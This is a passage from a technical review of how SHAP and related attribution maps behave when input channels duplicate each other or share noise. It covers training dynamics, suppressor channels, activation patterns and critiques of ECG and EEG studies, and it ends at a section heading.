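When two channels are exact copies, the training procedure determines how a classifier divides its weight between them, through the random starting weights, any penalty on large weights, and the type of model. The data cannot determine the division because every division gives the same predictions. When channels share only noise, by contrast, the data can lead a classifier to use a channel that contains no information about the class, and SHAP then attributes part of the prediction to that channel too.

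### Identical channels keep their initial difference

Consider the linear model $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, starts from random weights and repeatedly moves each one a small step in the direction that reduces the loss $\ell$, a measure of the model's error. The step is proportional to the slope of the loss:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_1}=\ell'(f)\,x_1,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_2}=\ell'(f)\,x_2 .$$

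If $x_1=x_2$ in every recording, the two slopes are always equal. Both weights then move by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them doesn't change during training.

Suppose a model predicts correctly when its weights on two identical channels add up to 1. One seed gives starting weights of 0.3 and −0.1, which add up to 0.2. Training has to add 0.8 in total, so each weight gains 0.4 and they end at 0.7 and 0.3. Another seed gives −0.2 and 0.4, which end at 0.2 and 0.8. The two models make the same prediction on every real recording. But if the channels average zero, interventional SHAP at the input $(1,1)$ gives (0.7, 0.3) for the first model and (0.2, 0.8) for the second, so the seed determines which channel ranks first. Conditional SHAP gives 0.5 to each channel in both models. Larger starting weights can leave the two channels with weights of opposite sign; for example,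 1.5 and −1.3 end at 1.9 and −0.9.

The same argument applies to the first layer of any neural network. The slope for a hidden unit's weight on a channel is the error signal that reaches the unit times the channel's value, so identical channels again produce identical slopes. This remains true for a convolutional filter, which adds up such products over time. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, also gives the weights equal steps because it computes each weight's step from that weight's own history of slopes. The steps can differ if training blanks out input channels at random, one at a time. In a network with many hidden units, each unit keeps its own starting difference between the channels' weights. The later layers determine how these differences combine, so the starting weights alone don't predict the overall split, but nothing in the loss pushes it towards equality.

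Raising $w_1$ and lowering $w_2$ by the same amount is a move in the null space of the data, the set of weight changes that leave every prediction on the training data unchanged. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) shows that, for a broad range of loss functions, gradient updates never move a linear model's weights in these directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that gradient descent starting from weights of exactly zero therefore finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which for two copies is 0.5 and 0.5. With other starting weights, it can end at any solution, and *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) uses this to steer training towards a chosen one.

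Duplicate channels in real data often differ in amplitude. If channel 2 is the same signal at twice the amplitude, the slope of the loss with respect to its weight is twice as large, so that weight grows twice as fast. Starting from zero, the weights end at 0.2 and 0.4. Since the second weight also multiplies a signal twice as large, channel 2 supplies 80% of the output. Rescaling every channel to the same variance before training removes this advantage.

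Nearly identical channels contain a little information about how to divide the weight between them, but training uses it slowly. For a linear model with squared error and two standardised channels with correlation $r$, the sum of the weights approaches its best value at a rate proportional to $1+r$, and the difference at a rate proportional to $1-r$. At a correlation of 0.99, the difference converges 199 times more slowly than the sum. By the time training has removed 99.9% of the error in the sum, it has corrected only about 3% of the error in the difference. If a network stops training at that point, the split between the channels still depends almost entirely on its random seed.

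### Penalties on large weights

A ridge penalty adds $\lambda(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ to the loss. Since

$$w_1^2+w_2^2=\tfrac12(w_1+w_2)^2+\tfrac12(w_1-w_2)^2,$$

and only the sum affects the predictions, the penalty is smallest when the weights are equal. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that with a small ridge penalty, gradient descent on a linear model ends close to the smallest-norm solution, whatever the starting weights.

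Weight decay, the usual form of this penalty in neural networks, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so the difference between two copies shrinks by the same fraction. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, a common form of weight decay multiplies each weight by 0.99999 per step. Halving the initial difference then takes about 69,000 steps, which is more than many networks train for. A network trained with weight decay may therefore still divide its weight unequally between copies.

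The Lasso penalises absolute values instead, with $\lambda(|w_1|+|w_2|)$. For exact copies whose weights must add up to 1, all splits without a negative weight have the same penalty, including 0.5 and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, and 1 and 0, so the choice among them depends on the fitting algorithm. A split with a negative weight has a larger penalty, since 1.5 and −0.5, for example, add up to 2 in absolute value. When the channels are close but not identical, the Lasso tends to keep the one that fits slightly better in the training sample and set the others to zero, so a new sample can change the choice. Two moderately correlated channels can both keep their weights if each contains information of its own, so Caraker and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that the Lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group at any correlation above zero.

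The Elastic Net combines the two penalties. It still sets many weights to zero, but its ridge part spreads weight across copies. Chen and colleagues tested the effect on their simulated drug response, which used gene measurements from real leukaemia patients, so many of the genes were correlated. With a Lasso, interventional SHAP had recovered fewer of the 40 relevant genes than conditional SHAP. When they replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, interventional SHAP recovered more of the 40, about as well as conditional SHAP had done with the Lasso. Tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds on a laptop, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

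This works because a Lasso can drop a gene that matters in favour of a correlated one, while the Elastic Net leaves some weight on both. But the method changes the model instead of the explanation. It suits a researcher who wants to find relevant genes with any model, but an Elastic Net's map doesn't help someone who has to explain a Lasso already in use.

### Trees and random filters

A decision tree splits the data on one channel at a time. If two channels are exact copies, every split on one is tied with a split on the other, and the software breaks the tie. Software that always takes the first column would give channel 1 all the splits, and therefore all the interventional SHAP credit, on every random seed. The map would look reproducible, but it would favor channel 1 over its copy only because of the column order. Software that breaks ties at random divides the splits about evenly between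 the two channels in a large ensemble.

Caraker and colleagues compare two kinds of ensemble for features that are correlated but not identical. In a random forest, each tree trains independently on a random resample of the data, so differences in which features the trees use average out as the number of trees grows. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones. Caraker and colleagues argue that the feature chosen first therefore captures most of the shared signal. They derive a predicted ratio of $1/(1-r^2)$ between its importance and that of the features correlated with it, which is 5.3 at a correlation of $r = 0.9$.

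Their own measurements show a much smaller imbalance than the formula predicts. They trained 100-round boosting models with 30 seeds on ten features in two correlated groups, and counted how often the trees split on each feature. At a correlation of 0.9, the favoured feature had 2.0 times as many splits as the others in trees with a single split, 1.3 times as many at depth 3, and 2.5 times as many at depth 10. The imbalance is smaller partly because one split captures only about 60% of a feature's signal, and later trees can get the rest from that feature or a correlated one.

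Classifiers in the ROCKET family, including MiniRocket, do not train their filters. The multichannel version assigns each filter a random selection of channels, so the random seed determines which filters can use channel 1, channel 2 or both. Identical channels have the same chance of selection, so with thousands of filters, the number using each channel should be similar, though seldom equal.

### How much do maps change after retraining?

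If a training procedure treats two channels alike and their signals are interchangeable, neither channel can have an advantage on average, so Caraker and colleagues conclude that each ranks first in half of all training runs. They also retrained models on 77 public datasets and found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of the datasets.

In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) measured how much the features with the highest SHAP values change when a model is retrained. Their models predict whether a shipment of medical supplies travels by air or by land and sea, and the data covered 5,964 shipments with 47 features each. They retrained every model 20 times and compared the five features with the highest average SHAP values. They scored two lists by dividing the number of features on both by the number on either, so lists that share three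 features score 0.43. Gradient boosting averaged 0.80, the random forest 0.76, and the baseline neural network 0.38.

The order of the models by stability was different when all 47 features were ranked. Logistic regression was the most stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.92 between runs, and the tree ensembles reached only 0.76 to 0.79 because their many unimportant features changed places. Different types of model also disagreed on the top five features, with an average overlap of 0.44, although their average accuracies ranged only from 83.3% to 86.8%. Each retraining used a new random split of the data as well as a new seed, and the features were not duplicated signals, so these figures don't isolate the effect of starting weights on which copy of a signal a model uses.

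*Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) has a set-up closer to that. Its networks train on the full dataset at every step, so the order of the examples can't cause variation. The remaining sources are the starting weights and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Coarser summaries may be more stable than individual values. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), a study of image classifiers, compares models by how they rank whole regions of an image and finds these comparisons stable across seeds, even though attribution maps can vary.

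Caraker and colleagues propose averaging absolute SHAP values over separately trained models, and report that using 25 or more models brings the rate of reversed rankings below 1%. When two channels are exact copies, their averages approach the same value. These averages describe what the training procedure tends to produce rather than the one model in use, which may well have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and would then be affected more by a failure of channel 1 than of channel 2.

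### Channels that share only noise

Suppose channel 1 records a class signal $z$, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, plus some noise $n$. Channel 2 records only the noise:

$$x_1=z+n,\qquad x_2=n .$$

Channel 2 alone predicts the class no better than chance. But $x_1-x_2=z$, so a model that subtracts channel 2 from channel 1 is always right. Channel 2 is a suppressor channel, which contains no information about the class but helps the model cancel noise in another channel. The seed doesn't matter much here, because no other linear combination of the two channels removes the noise, and using this one lowers the training loss.

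*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives the example of a model that detects epileptic seizures from activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to remove noise. An attribution map may highlight both regions, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the seizure involves both.

The following table shows the SHAP values of $x_1-x_2$ for two recordings of class $z=1$. The noise is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

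| Noise | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | (3, −2) | (0.82, 0.18) |
| −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | (−1, 2) | (0.38, 0.62) |

In the second recording, the interventional map shows channel 1, the only channel with class information, as evidence against the correct class, and channel 2, the noise channel, as evidence for it. Conditional SHAP also gives credit to channel 2, the suppressor. Channel 2 alone leaves the expected output at 0, so it contributes nothing when added first. When added after channel 1, it removes the uncertainty about the noise, and its SHAP value is half of the resulting change in expected output.

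A channel can also contain the class signal and serve mainly to cancel noise. If $x_1=z+n$ and $x_2=\tfrac12z+n$, where $z$ is the class signal and $n$ is shared noise, the model $2x_1-2x_2$ recovers $z$ exactly. With $z=1$ and no noise, interventional SHAP gives the channels 2 and −1, although both rise with the class signal. Channels have this structure when they record the same source at different strengths and share interference. A negative colour therefore doesn't show that the channel's signal points to another class.

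### From weights to patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem early because they often train linear models on recordings from many electrodes. In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed converting a model's weights into activation patterns, which describe how strongly the signal that the model extracts appears in each channel. Gjølbye and colleagues give the general formula as $A=\Sigma_XW\Sigma_S^{-1}$, where $W$ contains the weights, $\Sigma_X$ the covariances between channels and $\Sigma_S$ those between the model's outputs. For a model with a single output $\hat s$, this becomes

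$$a_i=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,\hat s)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)} .$$

In the example, $\hat s=x_1-x_2=z$. Channel 1 has a covariance of 1 with $z$ and channel 2 has none, so the weights $(1,-1)$ become the pattern $(1,0)$, where the suppressor, channel 2, has a value of 0.

For two exact copies, the formula gives $(1,1)$ whether the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8, or 1.9 and −0.9. The pattern doesn't depend on the seed, and the copies don't split the attribution as they do in SHAP. But the formula also gives $(1,1)$ for the weights $(1,0)$, when the model doesn't use the second channel. A pattern shows which channels contain the extracted signal, and these may not be the channels the model gets it from.

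Angrick, Ottenhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, applied the conversion to a decoder that turned one participant's brain activity into audible speech. The resulting map covered 119 electrode contacts and five time lags, with high values mainly in frontal areas. Angrick and colleagues write that the decoding models "predominately rely" on frontal activity from 150 to 200 milliseconds before the current moment. The map shows only that the decoded signal was strongest there, because a contact can have a high pattern value even when the decoder gives it almost no weight.

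The conversion is still used for brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for example, applies it to magnetic recordings because a decoder's raw weights are often assigned to sources that have no relevant signal and only help cancel noise.

### Which methods credit a suppressor?

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) calculates the outputs of many attribution methods for a slightly more general version of the example. Channel 1 contains the class signal and noise, channel 2 contains only noise, and the two noises are correlated but not identical. The best linear classifier gives channel 2, the suppressor, a weight proportional to this correlation.

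| Method | What it computes for a channel | Value for the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope of the output | not zero |
| Integrated gradients | slope, accumulated on a path from a reference input | not zero |
| LIME | weight in a simple model fitted around the input | not zero |
| Permutation importance | extra error after shuffling the channel | not zero |
| Interventional SHAP | Shapley value with unrelated background values | not zero |
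| Conditional SHAP | Shapley value with values that fit the known inputs | not zero |
| Activation pattern | covariance with the output | zero |
| FIRM | how much the average output varies with the channel's value | zero |
| Shapley value of $R^2$ | share of the variance explained by the full model | zero |

The three methods that give the suppressor zero all measure how a channel varies with the class or the model's output in real data. The last method gives zero if every calculation uses the full model's weights, but a nonzero value if one trains a new model for each set of channels, as the method originally required.

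Ignoring channels with small values doesn't solve the problem, because a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative channel. If channel 2 records the noise at a third of its strength in channel 1, the model has to give channel 2 a weight −3 times that of channel 1 to cancel the noise.

The same group had earlier tested trained models instead of formulas. For *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2023), Wilming, Budding and colleagues generated 100 datasets of small images, each with a class signal on the left side and a distracting signal that overlapped it in one corner and extended to the right side. They trained linear classifiers and scored how well each method ranked pixels with class information above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the strongest class signal, the classifiers were almost always right.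 Activation patterns and FIRM scored close to 1, SHAP did moderately well, and LIME and permutation importance stayed around 0.6. The SHAP version took correlations between pixels into account, but this was not enough to exclude suppressors.

### Extending patterns to neural networks

An activation pattern describes a whole linear model, but a SHAP map usually explains one prediction of a nonlinear one. Gjølbye and colleagues developed PatternLocal to apply the conversion there. It first fits a linear model with weights $w$ to the classifier's behaviour around the input, using LIME or KernelSHAP. It then takes real training examples, gives those near the input more influence, and computes the linear model's output $\tilde y=w^\top x$ for each. The score of input $i$ is

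$$a_i=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,\tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y)+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ stabilises the estimate when there are few nearby examples.

One example has three inputs, $x_1=s_1+d$, $x_2=s_2-d$ and $x_3=d$, and the class depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. The best classifier uses $x_3$ to remove the disturbance $d$ from the other two inputs. Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP give $x_3$ substantial importance, but PatternLocal gives it almost none.

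The proof that the method gives the suppressor a score of exactly zero uses the covariances of the full dataset, which match the local ones only if the neighbourhood around the input is wide. In a very small neighbourhood, the examples vary about equally in every direction, so the scores become proportional to the original weights and the suppressor gets a nonzero score again. The neighbourhood therefore has to be wide enough to reflect how the channels are correlated, but small enough for the linear approximation to hold.

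PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods on synthetic images in which the class depended on a combination of two shapes. When the shapes also moved and rotated against correlated noise, it did no better than simple edge detectors, which don't use the classifier. Gjølbye and colleagues also trained a network on brain scans with artificial lesions and compared the maps with ground-truth masks showing where they had placed the lesions. The table gives two error measures, and lower is better for both. The first is how far the attribution would have to move to match the mask, as a fraction of the greatest possible distance. The second is the share of attribution outside the lesions.

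| Method | Distance, full map | Share outside, full map | Distance, strongest regions | Share outside, strongest regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| GradientShap | 0.102 | 0.898 | 0.158 | 0.554 |

On the full maps, PatternLocal barely improved on LIME and did worse than integrated gradients and GradientShap, a gradient-based approximation of SHAP. When Gjølbye and colleagues kept only regions with an importance above 0.9, PatternLocal had the shortest distance, but 83% of its attribution still lay outside the lesions. The figure was about 55% for the two gradient methods, though their results varied greatly between images. The researchers consider the restricted comparison more realistic because people look mostly at the strongest regions. Even so,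 these results don't support their conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods.

### Should a map show suppressors at all?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the class. Without this guarantee, they say, people can't use attributions to check a model against expert knowledge, make scientific discoveries or find out what to change in the world. For example, if a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, it may be using sex to predict job performance, or it may be removing differences related to sex from another feature. The attribution alone doesn't distinguish these cases, which have very different implications for fairness.

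Chen and colleagues hold that an explanation of a model should be true to the model. On this view, a map should show suppressors because the model uses them. In the example with noise of standard deviation 2, suppose the sensor for channel 2 fails and always reads 0. The model $x_1-x_2$ then outputs $z+n$, and its accuracy drops from 100% to 69%. An engineer who had removed channel 2 from the map because it carries no information about the class would not have expected this drop. Haufe and colleagues accept part of this argument, agreeing that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses.

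They also question what "using" a feature means. If the source of the noise becomes stronger, $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise together and the output of $x_1-x_2$ stays the same, so in that sense the model is insensitive to the noise. If only the reading of channel 2 rises, the output falls. Interventional SHAP measures the effect of changing the reading alone, so its nonzero value for $x_2$ is correct as a measure of reliance.

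Readers go wrong when they take that value as evidence about the class. Wilming, Budding and colleagues describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model that corrects for sex diagnoses the disease more accurately, and a clinician who sees sex highlighted could wrongly conclude that it affects the risk. Comparing disease rates in men and women would reveal the error, but the SHAP value for sex would not.

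## Which real recordings have overlapping channels, and what have maps of them been taken to show?

In the standard 12-lead electrocardiogram, four of the twelve leads are sums and differences of two others. Tissue carries one brain signal to many scalp electrodes, and the skeleton makes joints fitted with body-worn sensors move together, so these signals also overlap, though less exactly. Researchers have nonetheless used maps of such recordings to recommend a lead for heart monitors or to argue that a network learned real physiology. The maps often support claims about timing better than claims about channels.

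### The 12-lead ECG

A 12-lead ECG uses ten electrodes, one on each limb and six on the chest. The right-leg electrode only helps to stabilise the measurement, so all six limb leads come from three voltages, at the right arm (RA), left arm (LA) and left leg (LL). *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Wearable 12-Lead Electrocardiographic Platform* (2026) gives the first three leads:

$$\mathrm{I}=LA-RA,\qquad \mathrm{II}=LL-RA,\qquad \mathrm{III}=LL-LA=\mathrm{II}-\mathrm{I}.$$

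The other three each compare one electrode with the average of the other two. For example, aVR is $RA-\tfrac12(LA+LL)$. *Design of a Wearable 12-Lead Noncontact Electrocardiogram Monitoring System* (2019) expresses them in terms of leads I and II:

$$\mathrm{aVR}=-\tfrac12(\mathrm{I}+\mathrm{II}),\qquad \mathrm{aVL}=\mathrm{I}-\tfrac12\mathrm{II},\qquad \mathrm{aVF}=\mathrm{II}-\tfrac12\mathrm{I}.$$

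The six limb leads therefore hold two independent signals. The chest leads, V1 to V6, add six more, so the twelve leads hold eight. Some recorders rely on this. *BioShield-12* (2026), for example, describes a chest shield that measures only leads I and II and the six chest leads, and computes the other four limb leads. No chest lead is an exact combination of the others, but all six record the same heart against a shared reference.

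Suppose that at one moment lead I reads 0.5 mV and lead II reads 1.2 mV. Then III is 0.7, aVR is −0.85, aVL is −0.1 and aVF is 0.95. A model that reads III and a model that computes II − I both output 0.7, and they agree on every genuine ECG. So does a model that computes two thirds of aVF − aVL. A fourth model spreads its weights over the limb leads so that the sum of their squares is as small as possible, which is where gradient descent ends if all weights start at zero. With a zero reference, SHAP gives these maps:

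| Model | I | II | III | aVR | aVL | aVF | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| III | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| II − I | −0.50 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| ⅔(aVF − aVL) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Smallest weights | −0.10 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.70 |

The second map shows lead I as evidence against the prediction, while the first and third show it as irrelevant. Lead aVR gets no credit in any of the four maps, but adding a multiple of I + II + 2aVR, which is always zero, to a model would give it credit too. Conditional SHAP would give all four models the same map, as it did for the four spike-detecting models.

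Common preprocessing doesn't remove the overlap. Applying the same filter to every lead leaves the identities intact. Dividing each lead by its own standard deviation makes their coefficients vary between recordings, but within a recording each limb lead is generally still an exact combination of two others. Setting lead III to zero while keeping I and II usually creates an ECG that no voltages at the three electrodes could produce.

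### Electrodes on the scalp

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages on the scalp. The currents that produce them spread through the brain, skull and skin, an effect called volume conduction. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Cross-Subject Intracranial EEG Reconstruction from Scalp Recordings Using Multi-Scale Cross-Attention Transformers*, give the usual model:

$$x(t)=L\,y(t)+\varepsilon(t).$$

Here $y(t)$ is the activity of the brain's sources, $x(t)$ the voltages at the electrodes and $\varepsilon(t)$ noise. The matrix $L$ describes how strongly each source reaches each electrode. A single source usually reaches many electrodes, and does so instantly. *A Tutorial Review of Functional Connectivity Analysis Methods and Their Interpretational Pitfalls* (2016) demonstrates the effect by simulating 50 sensors that each also picked up the 15 nearest sources on either side. Nearby sensors appeared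 to be connected even though none of the sources interacted.

The choice of reference also makes EEG channels overlap. An EEG channel is always a difference between two voltages, and as *The Influence of EEG References on the Analysis of Spatio-Temporal Interrelation Patterns* (2019) explains, no point on the body is electrically neutral. If every channel uses the same reference electrode, that electrode's fluctuations appear in all of them. The amount of overlap therefore depends on a processing decision. *The Effect of Electroencephalogram (EEG) Reference Choice on Information-Theoretic Measures* (2017) compared four reference schemes and found the least statistical dependence between channels with the Laplacian, which compares each electrode with its neighbours, and the most with linked mastoids, a reference taken from behind the ears.

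Another common scheme subtracts the average of all electrodes from each one. The channels then sum to zero at every moment, an exact identity like those of the ECG. Suppose three electrodes then read 4, −1 and −3 microvolts. A model that outputs the first electrode's value gives 4, and with a zero reference its map is (4, 0, 0). Subtracting 1 from every weight gives the model $-x_2-x_3$, which makes the same prediction on every recording but has the map (0, 1, 3).

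Even a map that correctly shows which electrodes a model relies on doesn't show which brain areas it relies on. *Which Reference Should We Use for EEG and ERP practice?* (2019) points out that different arrangements of sources in the brain can produce the same scalp voltages. Researchers can estimate the sources first and attribute the model's output to those, but the estimate needs further assumptions.

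### Sensors on a moving body

An accelerometer measures gravity as well as movement. When the device is still, the squares of its three axis readings add up to a constant, so two readings determine the third apart from its sign. Tilting the device changes at least two readings at once. Two sensors strapped to the same forearm share its rotation and much of its acceleration, because the forearm is nearly rigid.

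The channels for tracked joints overlap because bones have fixed lengths. Raising the upper arm moves the elbow and the wrist together, and a step to the side shifts every joint. In the MilitaryPress recordings, people press a bar overhead, which raises both wrists at nearly the same time. A map with strong colours on the right wrist may therefore reflect how training divided the model's reliance between the two wrists. Unlike the ECG identities, this overlap varies within a recording, because a wrist can bend while the elbow stays still.

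### Does a high SHAP value make V6 the best lead?

In *Explainable Parallel CNN-LSTM Model for Differentiating Ventricular Tachycardia from Supraventricular Tachycardia* (2025), Teimouri-Jervekani, Nasimi and colleagues trained a network to distinguish two fast heart rhythms that look alike on an ECG. Ventricular tachycardia starts in the heart's lower chambers and can be fatal. Supraventricular tachycardia with aberrancy starts above those chambers and is usually less dangerous. They divided recordings from 35 patients, 11 of whom had the ventricular form, into 6,257 half-second segments. The network processes each lead in a separate branch before combining them. It correctly classified 95.6% of segments from patients left out of training.

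Teimouri-Jervekani and colleagues combined SHAP values by lead, named V6, on the left side of the chest, the "most critical" lead, and recommended prioritising it in ECG monitoring. Large SHAP values can support the claim that the network's output depended on V6. But the recommendation depends on which lead carries the most useful information, and testing that would require comparing classifiers trained on different leads. The paper reports neither that comparison nor a test of the trained network without V6.

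Ranking leads individually also puts the six limb leads at a disadvantage, because they carry only two independent signals and this network can spread its use of those signals over six branches. No combination of the other leads exactly reproduces V6, so its attribution is less likely to be split, and it could rank first even if the network relied more on the limb leads as a whole.

Cardiologists use V6 along with other chest leads for this diagnosis. In the Brugada criteria, a standard set of rules, the first step uses all six chest leads and the last uses the shape of the signal in V1 and V6.

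The overlays in the paper show when SHAP values peak within each lead, but they don't help compare leads. They put a red dot on each sample whose SHAP value is at least one standard deviation above the mean for its lead. A lead with tiny SHAP values can therefore have as many dots as one with large values, and strongly negative values get none.

### Comparing a map with a cardiologist's marks

In *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*, Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues (2026) had better evidence to check their maps against, because two experts marked the intervals that supported their diagnosis in 20 recordings. CineECG converts a 12-lead ECG into a path through a three-dimensional model of the heart. The researchers trained a residual network on 8,000 other 12-lead ECGs, each cut to 400 milliseconds, to separate normal from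 abnormal recordings, and it reached 83% accuracy.

Dobiczek and colleagues measured agreement with the Dice score, which is twice the size of the overlap divided by the combined size of the two marked regions, so 1 means perfect agreement. They tried four attribution methods, including two that estimate SHAP values, and integrated gradients scored best. KernelSHAP's values had almost no rank correlation with the experts' marks, but this is little evidence about exact SHAP values, because the researchers allowed KernelSHAP only 100 runs of the network per recording to estimate at least several hundred values.

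The main example is a patient with left anterior fascicular block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. The network classified the recording as abnormal with over 99% certainty, and the integrated-gradients map had a Dice score of 0.71. The map's values were high between 30 and 100 milliseconds, strongest in leads III and V3, and close to zero in aVR.

Differences in the map between limb leads are hard to interpret. The cardiologist had pointed to a characteristic shape in aVL, while the map was strongest in III. These could be the same finding, since aVL equals (I − III)/2. Leads I and II together contain all the information in aVR, so the network may have used that information even though the map's values in aVR are low.

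Integrated gradients also multiplies the average slope of the output by the signal's distance from a reference. With a reference of zero, the default in one of the libraries the researchers used, a lead near 0 mV gets little attribution even if the network is very sensitive to it. Dobiczek and colleagues noticed that attribution in V5 and V6 dipped where the signals approached zero and suggested vanishing gradients as the cause, but the multiplication alone could explain the dip.

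The timing is more informative because the lead identities hold separately at every moment. Using them to rewrite a model moves credit between leads but not between times, so every row in the table of four models adds up to 0.7. The timing could also have turned out wrong. When the researchers trained a second network on the CineECG paths alone, its map for the same patient was concentrated in the first 25 milliseconds, before the part of the heartbeat that the block affects.

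There is still reason for some caution about this agreement. The score of 0.71 comes from one patient, and the average over all 20 was 0.47. Dobiczek and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest score and counted only the leads that the expert had marked, so a map could highlight any number of other leads without lowering its score. If the expert had marked 30% of the heartbeat, a map that marked all of it would score 0.46, so an average of 0.47 may be little better than marking everything.

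The average rose to 0.56 when the researchers added up the attributions of all twelve leads at each moment and projected the totals onto the CineECG path. One would expect an improvement if how attribution is divided between leads is partly arbitrary but its timing is not. The sum has to keep the signs, because for the model II − I, adding absolute values gives 1.7 instead of 0.7. The comparison is also imperfect because the two averages use different marks, which the experts made separately on the ECG and the CineECG path.

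The projected maps matched the experts' marks slightly better when the network and the expert disagreed about the diagnosis (0.57) than when they agreed (0.50). Dobiczek and colleagues conclude that attribution can find the abnormality even when the classifier gets the answer wrong. A simpler explanation is that the experts' marks and the maps both concentrate on the QRS complex, the large spike in each heartbeat. The researchers observed that attribution was stronger on large, fast changes than on the lower, longer T wave. Comparing the experts' marks with the height of the signal would show how much of the match comes from this shared focus on the spike.

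### Expected electrodes in EEG maps

EEG researchers often check a map against known brain anatomy. In *DSAINet*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a network with about 77,000 parameters on ten public datasets and drew saliency maps, which colour each electrode by its influence on the output. In several datasets, people imagined moving a hand, their feet or their tongue, and the maps were strongest around C3, Cz and C4, electrodes over the areas that control movement. From these and similar results, Ma and colleagues conclude that the network learned "physiologically meaningful" spatial representations.

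For the OpenBMI dataset, the researchers had kept only 20 electrodes, all above the motor cortex, so the map could hardly have highlighted any other region, although the sharp peaks at C3 and C4 are more specific. The PhysioNet-MI dataset had 64 electrodes covering much more of the head, and its map also highlighted frontal electrodes, including F7 and F8. Ma and colleagues attribute this to movement planning. But F7 and F8 also pick up eye movements, and the paper describes no preprocessing step to remove those signals. If highlights at both central and frontal electrodes count as confirmation, it is hard to say which map would have counted against the network.

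A third dataset provides better evidence that the central electrodes carry useful information. It has only three channels, C3, Cz and C4, and the network identified the imagined hand in 76.4% of trials from people it had not trained on, compared with about 50% for guessing. This doesn't show that a network with 64 electrodes relies on the same three. Such a network could get the same signals from neighbouring electrodes, or use C3 partly as a suppressor channel to cancel noise.

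Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about two tasks in *A Sliced-Wasserstein Framework on Correlation Matrices for EEG Decoding*. In one, people watched lights flickering at five different rates, and the network had to identify the rate from their EEG. A gradient map for one participant was strongest at Oz, over the visual cortex. In the other task, the network detected whether a spelling program had just shown its user an error. The map for one participant was strongest at FCz, over the middle of the frontal lobe, between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds. Hu and colleagues conclude that the network uses real brain responses "rather than session-specific artifacts".

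The maps can't rule out such artifacts, since something peculiar to one session could also appear at Oz or FCz. The accuracy figures are better evidence. The network, trained on three sessions and tuned on a fourth, identified the flicker rate in about 69% of segments from a fifth, compared with 20% for guessing.

Of the two tasks, timing is useful evidence only in the error task. The error response follows a specific event, and a peak between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds was not guaranteed. Hu and colleagues also emphasise a peak between 0.25 and 0.75 seconds for the flickering lights. But they had cut the recordings into one-second segments starting one second after the flicker began, so these times don't measure a delay from its onset. The response also repeats with the flicker, every 0.1 seconds for a 10 Hz light. The signal is therefore redundant over time as well as across electrodes, and the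 network could get much the same information from many parts of the segment.

Yau, Center and colleagues (2025) interpret their maps more carefully in *Uncovering EEG Patterns Consistently Associated with Cybersickness Discomfort*. They studied people who felt unwell in virtual reality while listening to beeps. They trained three types of network with several seeds on data from 29 people, then repeated the analysis on a second dataset of 36. In both datasets, attribution was high for left frontal, central and right parietal electrodes, and for the period from about 80 to 260 milliseconds after a beep. They warn that each electrode mixes many sources, that nearby electrodes and moments are highly correlated, and that they can't determine what the networks detected.

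Repeating the analysis across seeds, networks and datasets makes it less likely that the map reflects an arbitrary choice between electrodes in one training run, but it doesn't show that the networks detected discomfort. In the second dataset, each participant had a single label, high or low discomfort, for the whole session. The networks were right only about half the time for people who were not in the training data. After further training on some of each person's own data, accuracy rose to between 74% and 92%, but a network could reach this by learning to always give that person's one label. In the first dataset, where some participants had both labels, the best average accuracy for those people was 57.7%. The maps were made after this further training, and only for participants whose data the networks classified with more than 75% accuracy. They may therefore show how the networks recognised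 individual people. Agreement between seeds would not rule this out, because every network learned from the same labels.

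## How well do the maps do in tests, and do the tests survive duplicated channels?

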